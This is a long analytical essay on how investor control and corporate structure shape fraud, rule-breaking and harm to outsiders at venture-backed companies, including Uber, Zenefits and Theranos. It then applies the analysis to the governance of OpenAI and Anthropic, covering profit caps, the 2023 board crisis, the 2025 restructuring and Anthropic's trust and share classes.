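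Fraud at the companies they backed has had clearer consequences for venture firms. *Disciplining Delegated Monitors* (Tian, Udell and Yu, 2015) examines venture-backed companies that went public between 1995 and 2005 and were later sued over false accounts from around the time of the IPO. Afterwards, their venture investors raised less from limited partners, took fewer companies public, and worked with less reputable venture firms and lower-ranked investment banks. The damage was greatest for firms that had invested early and led the funding, and for those with the best reputations. Firms that had sold their shares long before the fraud suffered very little.

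The two studies can both be right, since one follows founders and the other follows the venture firms that were supposed to monitor them. But the evidence on venture firms comes from a period when investors controlled more boards. Tian and colleagues also found milder punishment when business conditions made fraud more common, so venture firms may be punished less during a boom.

Being cheated also makes investors more cautious. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* finds that venture firms that had been cheated then invested less in new startups, compared with firms that had not.

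Venture firms can be sued as well. About 25% of active firms in one sample were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and mid-2025 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, 2026). When a startup collapses, people who lost money look for someone who can still pay (Epstein, *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation*, 2026). A court let shareholders of the biotechnology company Zymergen pursue claims against venture firms that had allegedly controlled it before its IPO (Intelligize, *SEC Goes After "Fake It Till You Make It" Fraudsters*). The risk of a lawsuit gives venture firms a reason to watch their companies closely, but it could also make them reluctant to take control.

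### Harm to investors and harm to outsiders

Investors have a reason to stop a founder from inventing revenue, because anyone who values a company on a false revenue figure will pay too much for its shares. Epstein reports that Roy Lee, who runs the AI startup Cluely, admitted in March 2026 that a reported annual revenue figure of $7 million was false.

Among the cases that Dyck and colleagues collected, investors were victims in 89% of those brought by the US securities regulator and 69% of the criminal cases. The general public were victims in 6.5% and 22%, respectively. The study is therefore mainly evidence about whether control protects investors.

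Suppose the single investor who would pay $1 million for an audit to protect a $50 million stake could also pay $1 million for a safety test. An accident would cost outsiders $1 billion and the investor $4 million, and the test would lower the chance of one by 5 percentage points. The test would prevent an expected $50 million of harm to outsiders but save the investor only $200,000. An investor who controlled the board and cared only about money would order the audit and skip the test.

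Sometimes the same lie harms both investors and patients. Theranos raised hundreds of millions of dollars by claiming that it had invented a better way to test blood. The technology did not work as the company said, and investors lost their money while patients received wrong diagnoses and late treatment. If investors had insisted on independent proof that the tests worked, they would have protected patients too. Many of the largest investors were wealthy families rather than venture firms with experience in medicine.

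Employees can also report fraud, but at Theranos that was not enough. A study described in University of St. Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down* attributes the fraud's persistence to Holmes's concentrated influence, weak safeguards and employees' strong loyalty to the company's mission. Such loyalty could also be a weakness at AI laboratories that recruit people who believe in their mission.

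In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but not of defrauding patients. A separate jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's former president, of both.

Laws that protect investors can make it expensive to lie about safety. After the ride-hailing company Lyft went public in 2019, shareholders accused it of misrepresenting, among other things, how often sexual assaults involving its drivers and passengers occurred. Lyft settled for $25 million, which went to shareholders and their lawyers, not to people who had been assaulted.

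Such class actions are much harder to bring against a private company, because each investor has to prove that they relied on the false statement. In a public market, courts can presume that shareholders relied on the share price, which reflected the false statement. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a false claim about the safety of its models would expose it to more legal risk than it would have before the listing. The risk would also be greater than OpenAI would face for the same claim, because OpenAI is still private.

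But a company can avoid this risk by disclosing a danger and going ahead anyway. Anthropic has warned investors that its models may soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy. Shareholders who read that warning would struggle to argue later that the company had hidden the risk. The warning is much less help to someone who owns no shares and is harmed by the model.

More investor control could therefore reduce deceit without raising safety spending, and might even lower that spending. Investors with a board majority can dismiss a founder for delaying a profitable product as well as for faking revenue. Dyck and colleagues recorded who was harmed in most of their cases, so researchers could check whether founder control also predicts harm to the public. That check would cover at most about 65 cases, all involving deception, so it would miss accidents at companies that had been truthful.

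## How venture-backed companies treat rules and harm to outsiders

Investors rarely want a founder to deceive them, but they may gladly fund one who breaks rules that protect other people. Some well-known venture-backed companies made breaking such rules part of their business plan.

### Breaking a law in order to change it

Barry and Pollman (2016) define "regulatory entrepreneurship" as entering a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. For example, Uber sold rides in cities that required taxi licences, and Airbnb let people rent out their homes in cities that restricted short stays to hotels. Established companies lobby too, but mostly to protect businesses that are already legal.

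The strategy usually begins with reading the law in the company's favor. Old rules rarely mention a new kind of product, so the company can argue that they don't apply and start selling without asking permission. It then tries to grow "too big to ban", meaning so popular before regulators react that a ban would be politically difficult.

If officials do act, the company asks its users to help oppose them. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a limit on Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car, and its supporters sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan.

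This works best for companies that can add users cheaply and contact them often, and against local rules that elected officials can change. A company facing city rules can start in the friendliest cities and survive a few defeats. Napster, which let people share music files, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, had to fight over national copyright law in federal court. Both lost and went bankrupt, despite Napster's popularity.

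The type of penalty also matters, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. In some US states, running an unlicensed money transfer business is a crime punishable by prison, and Barry and Pollman report that payment startups have been more careful as a result.

Startups suit this strategy because they have little established business to lose and their investors accept years of losses. But Barry and Pollman argue from well-known cases, which can't show whether venture-backed companies break rules more often than others. Google was already a large public company when it persuaded California and several other states to allow tests of self-driving cars on public roads. Changing a law can do more good than harm. Tesla fought state laws that mainly protected car dealers by stopping carmakers from selling directly to customers.

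### Selling below cost

Growing too big to ban is expensive, and *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) offers a reason for investors to pay for it.

In ordinary predatory pricing, a dominant company sells below cost until its rivals leave the market, then raises prices to recover its losses. Some economists doubted that this could be profitable, because new rivals can enter once prices rise. Since 1993, US courts have required plaintiffs to show that the company was likely to recover its losses, which has proved nearly impossible.

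Venture investors can profit even if a startup never recovers the money it loses by undercutting its rivals. They fund those losses while the startup takes most of the market. The investors and founders then sell their shares to buyers who expect high profits later.

For example, investors might spend $2 billion on discounts that win a startup most of its market. If the startup can keep that market and raise prices, it will be worth $20 billion, and otherwise nothing. Buyers who think the chance of success is 30% would pay $6 billion for the company, so the first investors would make $4 billion. If the true chance is 5%, the company is worth $1 billion on average, so on average the buyers lose $5 billion and the two groups together lose $1 billion.

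If the buyers had known the true chance, they would have paid only $1 billion, and the people who funded the discounts would have lost money. The strategy makes money only if buyers overestimate the chance of success or the true chance is above 10%. Private companies don't have to publish their accounts, which makes it easier for buyers to be too optimistic. Wansley and Weinstein argue that WeWork followed the same strategy, which failed soon after the company's listing documents revealed its finances.

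Low prices don't prove that a company is trying to destroy its rivals. A new marketplace often has to pay for its first users, because neither drivers nor passengers will use an app without the other. Wansley and Weinstein reply that Uber kept its discounts long after it had enough drivers and passengers. But its competitor Lyft was discounting too, and to an outsider, a price war between two companies that both hope to survive looks much like an attempt by one to destroy the other.

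Uber had just reported its first operating profit when their article appeared. It made an operating profit of $2.8 billion in 2024, so the investors who bought its shares hoping for later profits were not simply fooled.

### Uber

Uber first offered rides from professional drivers in black cars. When Lyft and another startup, Sidecar, let people drive passengers in their own cars, Uber asked San Francisco's regulators to stop them. The city didn't enforce its taxi rules, so Uber copied its competitors. In Paris, it kept a similar service running after a new law made it illegal, and it paid its drivers' fines.

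Uber's investors almost certainly knew that it was undercutting taxis. Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, sat on Uber's board. In 2014 he posted an Uber advertisement on his blog promising fares 50% lower than a taxi's.

In June 2016 a Paris court fined Uber €800,000, half of it suspended, and imposed smaller fines on two executives. Uber had operating losses of about $12 billion from 2014 to 2018, so discounts and other costs of growth mattered far more to its investors than a fine of that size. Benchmark put $9 million into Uber's first major round in 2011 and made about $5.8 billion on its investment.

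Passengers gained from cheap rides, at least for a while. Taxi companies and their drivers bore some of the losses, and some of the companies went bankrupt. Wansley and Weinstein add that a taxi driver might have bought a car to work for Uber without realising that investors were subsidising the pay. The driver would still owe money on the car after the subsidy ended.

Uber also took risks with people's physical safety. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state testing permit, which would have required it to report crashes. California cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its test cars there hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road.

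The California permit might not have prevented the death, since Uber obtained one in 2017. But people could immediately see who was responsible. After the crash and several other scandals, some passengers switched to Lyft, and Uber eventually abandoned its self-driving project after spending more than $2.5 billion on it.

### Zenefits

Zenefits broke insurance licensing rules in secret. The company, founded in 2013, gave away software for managing staff and earned more than 90% of its revenue from commissions on health insurance. Its salespeople needed a state insurance licence, and California required applicants to spend 52 hours on a course before taking the exam. In June 2013 the co-founder and chief executive, Parker Conrad, gave some staff a program that kept the online course's timer running whether or not anyone was studying.

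Managers sent the program to about 100 employees, according to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The employees still had to pass the exam. Conrad told the head of sales in mid-2014 that staff should stop using the program, but neither of them told anyone else, and new staff kept receiving it until late 2015.

Zenefits also let people sell insurance without a licence. By early 2014 it was selling in all 50 states, but it didn't require staff to hold licences outside California and Arizona. According to an internal estimate, employees who may have lacked the right licence sold nearly 2,000 of about 8,000 policies in California.

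Zenefits co-founder Conrad knew that some employees were selling insurance without licences. Zenefits did not tell the investors who put in $66.5 million in June 2014. It told those who put in $500 million in May 2015 that some staff "may" have sold policies without a licence. When one of them asked for details, Zenefits answered that it was more than 90% compliant and might face penalties of $5,000 to $10,000. A month after that round, Conrad and his co-founder sold some of their shares to one of the investors.

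Zenefits reported itself to regulators in November 2015, when it learned that a news story was coming. At least 40 state regulators imposed penalties totaling more than $11 million, about a third of it suspended. California suspended half of its fine because the company had worked to fix the problem, according to Fortune (2016). Conrad resigned in February 2016, later paid the SEC about $534,000, and gave up his California licence and paid $66,000 in costs, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

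In June 2016, Zenefits gave its investors extra shares in exchange for dropping their legal claims, adjusting their stakes as if they had invested at a valuation of $2.0 billion instead of $4.5 billion. The extra shares lowered the value of Conrad's stake by about $67 million, more than 100 times what the SEC and California had made him pay personally. He launched another software company in March 2017.

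The investors probably did badly as well. The private equity firm Francisco Partners later acquired Zenefits and sold it to TriNet, a staffing services company, on undisclosed terms (TriNet, 2021).

Both sets of investors followed their own interests. Uber's investors funded a company that broke rules in public and became more valuable by doing so. Zenefits' investors objected when they discovered violations that reduced the value of their shares. The SEC order describes losses to investors but doesn't identify any policyholder who received worse insurance, so the strongest financial penalty came from investors, whom the licensing rules were not mainly meant to protect.

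### Studies of social responsibility

Alakent, Goktan and Khoury (2020) compared venture-backed companies with others on matters such as labour policies and carbon emissions. The venture-backed companies had worse records, which also improved more slowly, according to Portland State University's *New PSU study spotlights the dark side of venture capitalist funding*. They did significantly better if their venture investors had a commitment to responsible investment.

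The venture-backed companies also had fewer assets, lower sales and lower profit margins. A small company that is losing money may have a weak record because it can't afford the staff to write and enforce policies, whoever its investors are. Responsible investors may also choose companies that already behave well.

Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Venture Capital Backing and ESG Disclosure in Private Firms* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues that found companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance was lower while venture investors held shares and improved after they left. Drobetz and colleagues found in 2024 that venture or private equity backing improved ESG performance at small and medium-sized companies, especially those at higher risk of failure.

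The 2026 study measures what companies write about these subjects, using archived homepages of 7,303 venture-backed US companies and 29,495 other private companies from 2013 to 2023. Its researchers counted how often 67 environmental, social and governance terms appeared per 10,000 words of text. The table gives the differences between the two groups after adjusting for company age, fast growth, industry and year.

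| Stage of company | Compared with companies that had not yet raised venture money | Compared with other private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before venture money | – | 14–16% lower |
| Round 1 | No clear difference | About 16% lower |
| Round 2 | No clear difference | 11–12% lower |
| Round 3 | 7–8% higher | 5–6% lower |
| Rounds 4 and 5 | 15–16% higher | No clear difference |
| Round 6 or later | 28–29% higher | About 11% higher |

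Investors may gradually make companies more professional, as the researchers suggest. But only successful startups reach a sixth round, and the main comparison doesn't follow the same companies over time. If startups that write more about these subjects are more likely to survive, the averages would rise even if no company changed its homepage.

A company's words are also weak evidence of its conduct. Among listed companies, an increase of one standard deviation in the word measure was associated with an increase of only about 0.2 standard deviations in outside agencies' ratings. The link was weakest, at less than 0.1, for governance, the category closest to obeying rules. Neither Zenefits' timer program nor Uber's unlicensed rides would have lowered the companies' scores on the word measure.

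One result suggests that companies adjust their homepages for an audience. Companies without venture backing used these terms about 39% more in the year before going public, while venture-backed companies showed no such increase. Venture-backed companies may have already built up their disclosure, or they may have seen less need to impress public investors this way.

### Injuries, deaths and pollution under other kinds of finance

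The best evidence on physical harm comes from companies financed in other ways. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates at listed US companies rose with debt and when cash flow unexpectedly fell, and dropped when cash flow unexpectedly rose. This matches the earlier model of a startup with a short runway, in which safety spending falls as each dollar in the bank becomes more valuable.

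*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that yearly injury rates at publicly listed companies fell by 0.74 to 1.00 percentage points after a buyout, or 11% to 15% of their earlier average. Injuries might have been expected to rise, because private equity funds usually buy whole companies and borrow much of the price. Injuries did not fall in the same way after buyouts of companies that were already private, so part of the benefit may have come from escaping the pressure of public markets.

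In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied short nursing home stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They found that private equity ownership raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by about 11%. Private equity homes attracted healthier patients, so a simple comparison would hide such an effect. The researchers therefore used the distance between patients and nearby homes to separate the effect of ownership from differences in patients. Their estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

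*Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) compares public and private companies using US greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016. Private companies without a financial sponsor were less likely than public ones to pollute or to receive penalties from the environmental regulator, while private companies backed by investment funds were no different from public ones. Being private therefore did not by itself lead to more pollution.

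None of these studies directly tests venture capital. Compared with buyout funds, venture funds usually buy minority stakes and use little debt, and their companies depend much more on growth. The findings on cash shortages probably apply to startups better than the findings on buyouts do, because a startup can run short of cash without having borrowed.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, such as policies, words or injuries. The rest of the disagreement may depend on how much of the harm eventually costs the owners money.

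| Harm | Who bears it | Can buyers see it? | How soon it appears | What it costs the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed taxi rides | Taxi companies and drivers | Yes, but they like the low fares | Within months | Small fines |
| Unlicensed insurance sales | Possibly policyholders | Rarely | Perhaps never | Fines and angry investors |
| Workplace injuries | Employees | Rarely | At once | Insurance, lost work and fines |
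| Extra deaths in nursing homes | Patients | Rarely | Within weeks or months | Little, unless someone proves neglect |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | People everywhere | Rarely | Over decades | Often nothing, if the emissions are legal |

An employer usually knows about a serious injury the same day, and has to pay for insurance and find someone to do the injured worker's job. In the earlier model, much of this harm is part of L, the owners' own loss. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were worth less. A new owner that wants to raise a company's value therefore has a reason to prevent injuries, provided it has the cash.

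A nursing home that employs fewer nurses saves money immediately. If more of its patients die, families may not suspect the staffing, because many of the patients were already very ill. Most of that harm is in D, the loss to others that owners can ignore. The patients are customers, which shows that paying for a service does little to protect people who can't judge it or easily leave.

Buyers who can see a violation don't discourage it if they benefit from it. Uber's passengers knew they weren't riding in taxis, and many helped Uber fight the rules. Taxi drivers bore the loss but had no way to make Uber's customers pay for it.

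This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it across these industries. Debt, government payments and the skill of new managers also differ from case to case. A fair test would compare several kinds of harm at the same companies before and after they raised money, to check whether the hidden harms grew while the visible ones shrank.

### Which conditions AI developers resemble

AI developers cause or could cause several of these kinds of harm. Unreliable answers resemble workplace injuries in that the company responsible bears much of the cost, because business customers often notice bad answers and can switch to a competitor.

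Misuse is more like the nursing home case, since the people harmed may never learn which model a criminal used. They have less influence than nursing home patients because they never chose the developer. Harm that takes years to appear, such as harm from a weapon that a model helped someone begin to develop, is closer to pollution.

AI developers also have some of the political advantages that Barry and Pollman describe. They can add users cheaply, communicate with them every day and serve both rich and ordinary customers. Unlike Uber, most of them entered a business that no law prohibited, so they have had more reason to influence new rules than to break existing ones. Copyright is the main exception, since developers trained models on protected works before courts had settled whether this was legal. Napster's failure suggests that popularity helps a company less in copyright disputes than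 in disputes with local officials.

Penalties for breaking AI rules vary widely. A California law passed in 2025 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that break its safety and reporting rules. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum EU fine would be about $2.0 billion, close to the earlier upper estimate of the revenue lost in a quarter from a one-month delay. The maximum California fine for one violation would equal about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

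Even a large fine deters little if regulators rarely discover the violation. If they caught one violation in 20, a developer that cared only about money would treat a $2 billion fine as an expected cost of $100 million. Uber could not deny that its own car had killed someone, but an AI developer may not know that its model helped a criminal unless it keeps records and looks for misuse. Requiring developers to keep such records and report what they find could therefore strengthen the incentive to prevent harm, even without larger fines.

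## Corporate structures meant to keep investors from overriding safety

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change who makes their decisions and what their owners gain from those decisions. Weiss calls this approach "aligned structuring". Fines and reporting rules, by contrast, put pressure on a company from outside.

A profit cap limits what investors and employees can earn from their shares, and a charity receives anything above the cap. Shareholders who have reached the cap gain nothing extra from a more profitable but more dangerous release.

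A company can also give control to people with no financial stake in it. If directors own no shares and investors can't dismiss them, they don't lose money or their seats by delaying an AI model. In the earlier model of safety spending, they can count D, the harm to outsiders, as well as L, the owners' loss.

A company can become a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Directors of an ordinary company can spend on safety if they believe it will benefit shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also justify the spending by its benefit to other people, but the law doesn't set how much weight they must give that benefit.

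### When a 100-times cap takes effect

In 2019 OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of outside investors at 100 times their investment. Suppose one of them had paid $10 million for 1% of the company, and later rounds had diluted the stake to 0.64%. The investor's return would be capped at $1 billion, and the stake would be worth that much when the company was worth about $156 billion ($1 billion ÷ 0.0064).

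| Value of the company | Value of the stake without a cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $64 million | $64 million | Nothing |
| $156 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | Nothing |
| $852 billion | $5.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $8.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $7.0 billion |

The last two rows use OpenAI's valuations from March and November 2026. At valuations below $156 billion, this investor gains as much from growth as an uncapped one would. The cap therefore does nothing to slow a young company, which has the least to lose from an accident.

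Even so, a cap that investors will probably never reach can make their shares much less attractive. If returns follow the power law described earlier, with tail exponent a, the share of the average return that lies above a cap of c times cost is:

(m/c)^(a − 1) / a

Here m is the lowest return on the curve. If the average return is 2.5 times cost and the exponent is between 1.2 and 1.3, only about one deal in 700 or 800 would return more than 100 times its cost. But the cap would remove between 16% and 28% of the average return, because so much of it comes from those few deals.

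OpenAI reportedly gave later investors lower caps on their returns. Weiss cites a press report that Microsoft's return on its first $1 billion was capped at 20 times the investment, or $20 billion.

### OpenAI's first structure and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in promised donations. By March 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, so it set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled this company, and most of the board's members had no stake in the company. OpenAI later organised the business as a limited liability company, a legal form that allows managers' duties to be changed in the founding documents. OpenAI used those documents to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns.

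Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor. By 2024 it had reportedly committed more than $13 billion, and it also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote on the decision, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. But Microsoft soon announced that Altman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft, and almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Some investors considered writing down their stakes to zero.

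The employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

Five days after dismissing Altman, the board brought him back. Three of the four directors who had supported the dismissal lost their seats.

It is unclear how much the dispute had to do with safety. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, the cause was a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The board had full legal control, but it could not enforce a decision that the staff and the main supplier of money and computers opposed. Investors and employees might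 have reacted differently if the board had dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous release.

### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes, the deal depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. That December OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have full control. It argued that investors would not supply the sums it needed under its unusual existing structure. SoftBank later made half of its promised investment depend on a restructuring by the end of 2025.

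In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, legal scholars and others, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also suing to stop it. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still planned to remove the caps.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its owners now hold ordinary shares that gain in proportion to the company's value. The two attorneys general did not object, but they obtained commitments in return. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed the main ones in a public statement:

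- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, can observe meetings of the company's board but is not a member of it.
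- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who do not also sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

The commitment on safety issues is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a danger to the public against lost profit. Its effect depends largely on what the directors count as a safety issue. For example, they could treat an extra month of testing as a safety decision or as a commercial decision about the release date.

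Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general can step in, but Weiss cites legal scholars who say US states often enforce charity law weakly because they have few resources for it.

The foundation gave up much of its claim on extreme profits. Under the old terms, it would have received every dollar of profit left after all capped owners reached their limits. It would now receive about 22 cents of each of those dollars, plus whatever its rights to further shares add. Its power to appoint directors would stay the same if its stake shrank.

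### Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic set no cap on returns. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The Trust gained the right to elect directors in stages and now elects four of the seven.

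The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to list its shares, describe five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
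| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote fills the other three board seats, so the founders normally decide who gets them. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1%, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share expires once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

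Trustees can't order Anthropic to delay a model. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board could then dismiss the chief executive or instruct him to wait. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops's *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026).

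The Trust can lose its board majority if one seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he would have made the decision if the board had split evenly over a release.

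### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic's 2023 structure allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who helped design the structure called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" and defended this rule as a safeguard for shareholders. The required majority would increase over time, as people gained experience with the Trust and the company's technology became more powerful.

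Critics thought the safeguard might make the Trust worthless. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the Trust, loops found. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

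Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees would probably do so through their limited Class E voting rights. On this reading, outside investors can't overrule the Trust by themselves.

That protects the Trust from investors, but not from insiders who have a lot of money at stake. If a delay had cut the share price by 10% at the time of the listing, the average employee would have lost about $4.4 million on paper. The founders' personal interest is weaker than you would expect from their holdings, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Many employees also joined because they cared about safety, and some might side with the trustees.

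### What listing changes

Before the listing, preferred shareholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, and common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The general vote now fills all three seats. The listing therefore ended the venture investors' right to a seat of their own and gave the founders the deciding vote on who fills it.

Anthropic planned the extra votes partly to insulate its founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The company asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement (The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). This could make it easier to delay a model's release, but it weakens a check on the founders. In the fraud study described earlier, companies that listed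 with two classes of shares faced more shareholder lawsuits. Unlike Anthropic, most such companies have no outside body that elects a majority of the board, so the comparison may overstate the danger.

Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders suing a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties must together own at least 2% of its shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% of the company was worth more than $20 billion, while about 24,100 shares were worth $2 million.

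A shareholder could use such a lawsuit to demand more safety or more profit, and would probably lose either way. Judges defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest, and Weiss knows of no reported case in Delaware that tried to enforce a public benefit duty. A person who owns no shares can't bring this kind of case, even if one of the company's models has harmed them.

Weiss concludes that public benefit status adds little, because directors of ordinary companies already have almost as much freedom to spend on safety, and venture investors rarely sue founders. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024.

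### Pressure from those who supply money, computers and staff

Weiss's main objection is that legal control may matter little when someone else controls what a company needs to survive. Even directors who care only about the public may then give in.

In Weiss's example, a product has some net value to society, and adding a safety feature would raise that value by 10. The company's only investor wants to release the product immediately without the feature and threatens to shut the company down otherwise. If the company closes, the product's value to society is zero.

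| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | What the directors do under threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| –15 | –5 | Release nothing | 0 |
| –5 | 5 | Release nothing | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Release without the feature | 10 |

Without the threat, the directors would add the feature and release the product in the second and third cases. Under threat, they agree to release it without the feature only in the third case, where it still does some good. The more useful a company's products are, the easier it is for its directors to justify a compromise.

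The example assumes the investor would carry out the threat. An investor with $25 billion in Anthropic shares would lose a fortune by shutting the company down. Microsoft was in a much stronger position in November 2023. It could hire OpenAI's staff and already had a licence to its technology, so it could have kept much of what it had paid for even if OpenAI had collapsed.

OpenAI's case supports Weiss, but it also shows that formal control can matter. In 2025 the nonprofit's legal control gave two state attorneys general a reason to review OpenAI's plans and a chance to demand conditions, which they would not have had with an ordinary startup.

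Anthropic depends much less on any one investor's money. According to Zinner, it expects the share sales to add about $117 billion, after fees, to its already large reserve. Its suppliers have more influence, because their contracts set conditions for some of its financing and specify what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. But Zinner points out that these contracts don't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

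Employees could be harder to resist than investors. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a release and most of the researchers threatened to leave with him, the directors would have to choose between reinstating him and losing those researchers, much as OpenAI's board did with Sam Altman in 2023. The founders also control the general vote and could ask employees to help them overrule the Trust.

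### Whether outsiders can recognise danger

Well-meaning outside directors may fail to recognise a dangerous model. Weiss argues that founders who have worked on a technology for years understand it better than almost any outsider. Outside directors might also block a safe product because they distrust the founder's assurance that it is safe.

This objection explains little about OpenAI's failure in 2023, when the board lacked support and bargaining power, not technical knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, was the company's chief scientist. He changed his mind within days and signed the employees' letter.

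The objection applies more to Anthropic. Its trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The directors they had in place in early October were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz writes that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

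Anthropic counters that its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Weiss accepts that some dangers call for judgement about society more than technical skill. The trustees also choose directors and do not have to evaluate models themselves.

Outside directors who know less than a founder can still prevent more harm if they have less reason to ignore the dangers they see. Suppose a founder would recognise 90 of 100 dangerous models but hold back only 45 of them because waiting is expensive. Outside directors who recognised 60 and held back all of them would stop more dangerous models, though they might also delay more safe ones. Tests by independent evaluators would help the outside directors more than the founder, because the founder already knows more about the models.

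### Profits beyond the reach of a cap

A cap on what investors earn from their shares doesn't limit what they earn in other ways. Corporate investors took part in deals that made up 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023, according to figures cited by Weiss. In a survey of 79 corporate venture units, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims.

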